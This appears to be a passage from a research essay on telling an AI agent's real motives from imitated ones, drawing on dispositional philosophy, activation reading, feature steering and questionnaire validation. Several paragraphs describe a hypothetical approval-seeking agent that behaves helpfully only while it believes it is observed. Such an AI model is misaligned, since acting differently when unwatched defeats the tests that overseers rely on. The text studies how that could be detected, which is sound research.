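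On a dispositional view, a motive is a tendency to act in certain ways, so there is no need to look for a hidden cause behind the actions. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that explaining an action by a motive is like explaining that a glass broke because it was brittle. "Brittle" describes how the glass would react to being struck, not an event inside it that came before the break. Likewise, an agent has the motive to help if it would help across a wide range of circumstances, even if the helpful actions don't look alike. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) draws on the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea that different actions can express the same trait, as when an agreeable person comforts someone in one situation and compromises in another.

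Playing a saint doesn't make an actor kind. This seems to count against the dispositional view, but its defenders can answer that a disposition includes what he would do after the performance, when his kindness ends. Likewise, an agent that stops being helpful when its prompt is removed lacks the motive to help. But if it stays helpful whatever the prompt, whoever is observing, and whatever it must give up to help, calling its helpfulness "mere imitation" leads to the same predictions as calling it a real motive.

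That answer works only if someone knows how the agent would act in every relevant circumstance, and real tests cover few of them. An agent that seeks approval and suspects it is being watched in every test will look kind throughout, then stop helping when it becomes sure that nobody is watching. To predict how an agent will behave in untested conditions, a researcher needs to know what causes its behavior. This is the strongest practical argument for Borsboom and colleagues' account. The dispositional view is enough for a developer who makes claims only about conditions like those tested.

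### Reading a model's activations

Evidence from inside a model could help distinguish between causes that produce the same answers. In Lin's workflow, researchers need such evidence to claim that a model works like a human mind, but not just to describe its behavior. They can remove part of the model, copy activations from one run into another, or edit the model, and then check whether its behavior changes as expected under the proposed mechanism.

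Many studies only read the model's activations. Geng and colleagues found that a model's internal trait directions relate to one another much as human impressions do, and they also used these directions to judge characters from their dialogue. They gave the model lines spoken by 256 fictional characters it had not played when the directions were extracted, then compared the resulting trait profiles with human ratings of the same characters. The median correlation was 0.33 over all 385 traits and 0.40 over the 195 traits where the model's structure was closest to the human one.

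The failures are relevant to detecting motives. Little John's blunt lines made him look cold and self-interested, though people rate him as a warm companion. Geng and colleagues conclude that the method picks up the persona a character's words present, which can differ from the character's deeper disposition. An approval seeker and an agent that cares about others could present the same persona. Geng and colleagues also say their comparison doesn't show whether the model uses this trait structure when it produces text.

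Ma and colleagues use a model's activations to score its own traits. Across ten sets of reworded prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B's neuroticism score had a standard deviation of 18.1 points out of 100 on a 50-item questionnaire and 0.8 points with the activation method.

But the methods disagree about the level of a trait. Llama-3-8B's extraversion was 57.5 on the 50-item questionnaire, 74.0 on a 120-item one, 39.3 when an LLM judge scored free text, and 51.0 when measured from activations. The activation method uses prompted states as reference points, so a high score means that the model's default state resembles its state when prompted to perform the trait, but doesn't establish whether the default is also a performance.

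### Altering a model's activations

Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether an internal state affects behavior. Zhang and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

For each trait, the researchers wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one high and one low in the trait, and looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than the other. They then strengthened or reversed each candidate feature while the model answered open questions, and kept those that changed the answers in the expected way. The selected features still distinguished high from low reactions after the researchers reworded the texts, so the features do not depend only on particular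 words.

In each situation in the main test, a user wanted advice and the model picked one of several options. The trait score is the share of the model's valid answers that were high-trait options.

| Trait | Pushed down | Unaltered model | Pushed up | Difference between up and down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
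| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Steering one feature was enough to shift extraversion and neuroticism clearly in both directions, but openness hardly changed. At least 94 percent of the answers remained valid in every condition. Another steering method raised the neuroticism score to 0.93, but only 14 percent of the answers remained valid. It also lowered extraversion whether the researchers pushed the supposed extraversion direction up or down, so a direction's label needs checking before anyone relies on it.

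The same interventions changed the model's accuracy on tests of social abilities. Strengthening agreeableness improved anger management and ethical competence compared with weakening it, but reduced performance on several tasks that required the model to assert itself or carry out a plan. Zhang and colleagues find that these changes match human research. The match would be more convincing if they had written down each expected change in advance, because human studies report so many links between traits and abilities that a match is easy to find afterwards. The tests also measure skill in handling social situations, which a manipulative person can have too.

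These results partly meet Borsboom and colleagues' conditions, because the model contains features that change its answers when they are changed. But Zhang and colleagues found the features by comparing descriptions of how people react. The agreeableness feature responds to expressions of empathy and compassion. It could represent the kind of person the text is about, in which case strengthening it would make the model continue the text as a kinder character. A feature that represents the model's own concern for others would give the same results in these tests.

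To distinguish approval seeking from concern for others' welfare, a researcher could look for a feature that is active when the model's input mentions observers or evaluation, suppress it, and repeat the choice in which the model must give something up to help. An approval seeker should then help less, while an agent that cares about others' welfare should help as much as before. The researcher would not have to convince the model that nobody is watching, but would have to suppress unrelated features by the same amount as a control, since any disturbance might make the model less helpful.

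### Testing questionnaires on known motives

Researchers know some agents' motives in advance, so they can check whether a questionnaire reveals them. To do this, they use many agents with randomly chosen motive settings. Testers who don't know the settings give each agent the questionnaire and estimate its settings from its answers. The researchers then compare the estimates with the true values.

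A test score that correlates strongly with one motive can also reflect another. Suppose care for others and approval seeking vary independently and equally across 1,000 invented agents, and an agent's helpfulness score is the sum of the two. The score correlates with each motive at 0.71, which most psychologists would consider excellent, but a high score can't show which motive a particular agent has. Testers can separate the two by also recording how often each agent helps when it believes nobody is watching.

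The settings of agents in Bach's motive model would be hard to infer from their trait scores. Sixteen settings produce five scores, so many combinations of settings would fit equally well even if the scores were perfectly reliable. If the relationship were linear, the settings could vary in at least 11 independent ways without changing any score.

For example, the needs for competence and certainty return quickly in both the very open agent and the very neurotic one, so they might score similarly on a questionnaire about curiosity. To tell them apart, the test needs items or tasks about what happens after a failure, because failure carries a large penalty for the neurotic agent.

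Testers also need a way to get questionnaire answers from agents that have only motive settings. If the developer uses the scoring key to write a rule that turns settings into answers, the questionnaire will recover the settings by design, much as FATE-5's trained answers reproduce their target. If a language model is told the settings and fills in the questionnaire, the result mainly shows how well the model follows a description. It is fairer to have observers rate the agents' behavior on the questionnaire items. This tests whether the items can capture a motive from behavior, but not whether an agent can report its own motives.

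If a questionnaire can't recover motives that a programmer built into an agent, there is little reason to trust it with an agent whose motives are unknown. Success would support using the questionnaire for agents built in the same way, but it would be less conclusive for a language model, which may not have separate internal quantities that correspond to needs for affiliation or competence.
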